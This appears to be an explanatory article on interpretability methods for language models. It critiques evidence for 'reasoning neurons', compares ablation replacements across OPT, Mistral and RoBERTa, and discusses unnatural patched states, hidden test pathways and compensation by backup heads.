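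They added noise to these neurons' values. Accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 16.83% to 4.54%, but only to 11.37% when they added the noise to random neurons. This supports the claim that the reasoning neurons matter more than most. The comparison isn't quite even, because the disturbance to the layer's output is the noise multiplied by the neuron's activation. The average activation was 2.51 for the reasoning neurons and 1.15 for the random ones, so adding noise to the reasoning neurons probably disturbed the output about twice as much.

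Their explanations of what makes a prompt good rest on activation counts, not intervention. They counted how often reasoning neurons were among the ten most active in their layer while the model processed each prompt. Removing the equations from the worked solutions lowered the count from 1,119 to 842, and removing the text instead lowered it to 783. Accuracy fell both times, but these prompts were also shorter, so there were fewer positions at which a neuron could be active. Across all seven prompts compared, the correlation between count and accuracy is only about 0.12.

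The clearest exception is a prompt in which the name "Dawson" replaces the results of the sums. It had nearly the same count as the original (1,087), but accuracy fell to 7.58%. Replacing the results with wrong numbers hardly reduced accuracy. To explain the difference, Rai and Yao measured the overlap of all active neurons at the positions of the altered results. Overlap with the original prompt averaged 63.05% for wrong numbers and 14.91% for "Dawson". But two numbers probably share more active neurons than a number and a name do, whether or not the model reasons well.

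Researchers have concluded that activating reasoning neurons is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning. To test sufficiency, a researcher could use patching to copy the neurons' activations from the original prompt into a run on a prompt without equations, then check whether accuracy recovers.

### When ablation methods disagree

A necessity test has to replace a neuron's activation with another value, and the choice of value can matter more than the choice of neurons. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared several replacements in the same randomly chosen units, which were coordinates of attention-head outputs rather than feed-forward neurons. The table shows how often each model predicted the right token with half of these units ablated.

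| Replacement | OPT-1.3b | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Average activation | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Most common activation | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Activation from random tokens | 27.5% | 26.1% | 24.8% |

The first three replacements gave similar results, probably because most of these units have activations centred near zero. Resampling, which takes activations from another input, did far more damage. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer it to zeroing because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. Their preference is compatible with the damage from resampling because they recommend taking activations from a similar prompt, not from random tokens. The ranking of replacements can also change with the share of units ablated. When 90% of RoBERTa's units were ablated, accuracy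 was 11.2% with zeroing and 6.4% with the most common activation.

### Inserted states the model never normally has

Even activations from a real prompt can create an unnatural state, because they may never normally occur alongside the other activations in the run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such states are common across a wide range of intervention methods. Some models are also very fragile. When Rai and Yao tried their noise test on Llama 3 8B, adding a little noise to 10 to 20 random neurons reduced accuracy from 45.23% to less than 2%, so the test could not distinguish important neurons from others.

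More worryingly, a patch may produce the right answer through a route the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active when a patch put the model in an unusual state. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find out which successful patches depended on them.

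Measuring how far the patched state was from normal states didn't reliably identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model. A better method is to force each neuron in the later layers back into its normal range and measure how much of the answer's advantage disappears. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but much less reliably when only the combination of activations was unusual.

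Patches trained to succeed were especially likely to use a hidden pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on one grammar task, but only with a trained patch that had to avoid the direction known to carry the relevant information. Ordinary patches are probably safer than the 30% figure suggests, although checking neuron ranges can't rule out unusual combinations of activations.

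### Compensation by other components

Other parts of a model may also compensate for a component that a researcher disables. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, earlier work found that backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, disabling a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6, making the head look less important than it is.

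Compensation may even explain why some heads have similar activations across prompt formats but don't trigger the task when patched. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads could be a backup for the function-vector heads. If so, patching them in an intact model may reveal little. To test this, a researcher would have to disable the function-vector heads, check whether the model can still do the task, then disable the similar heads too and check again.
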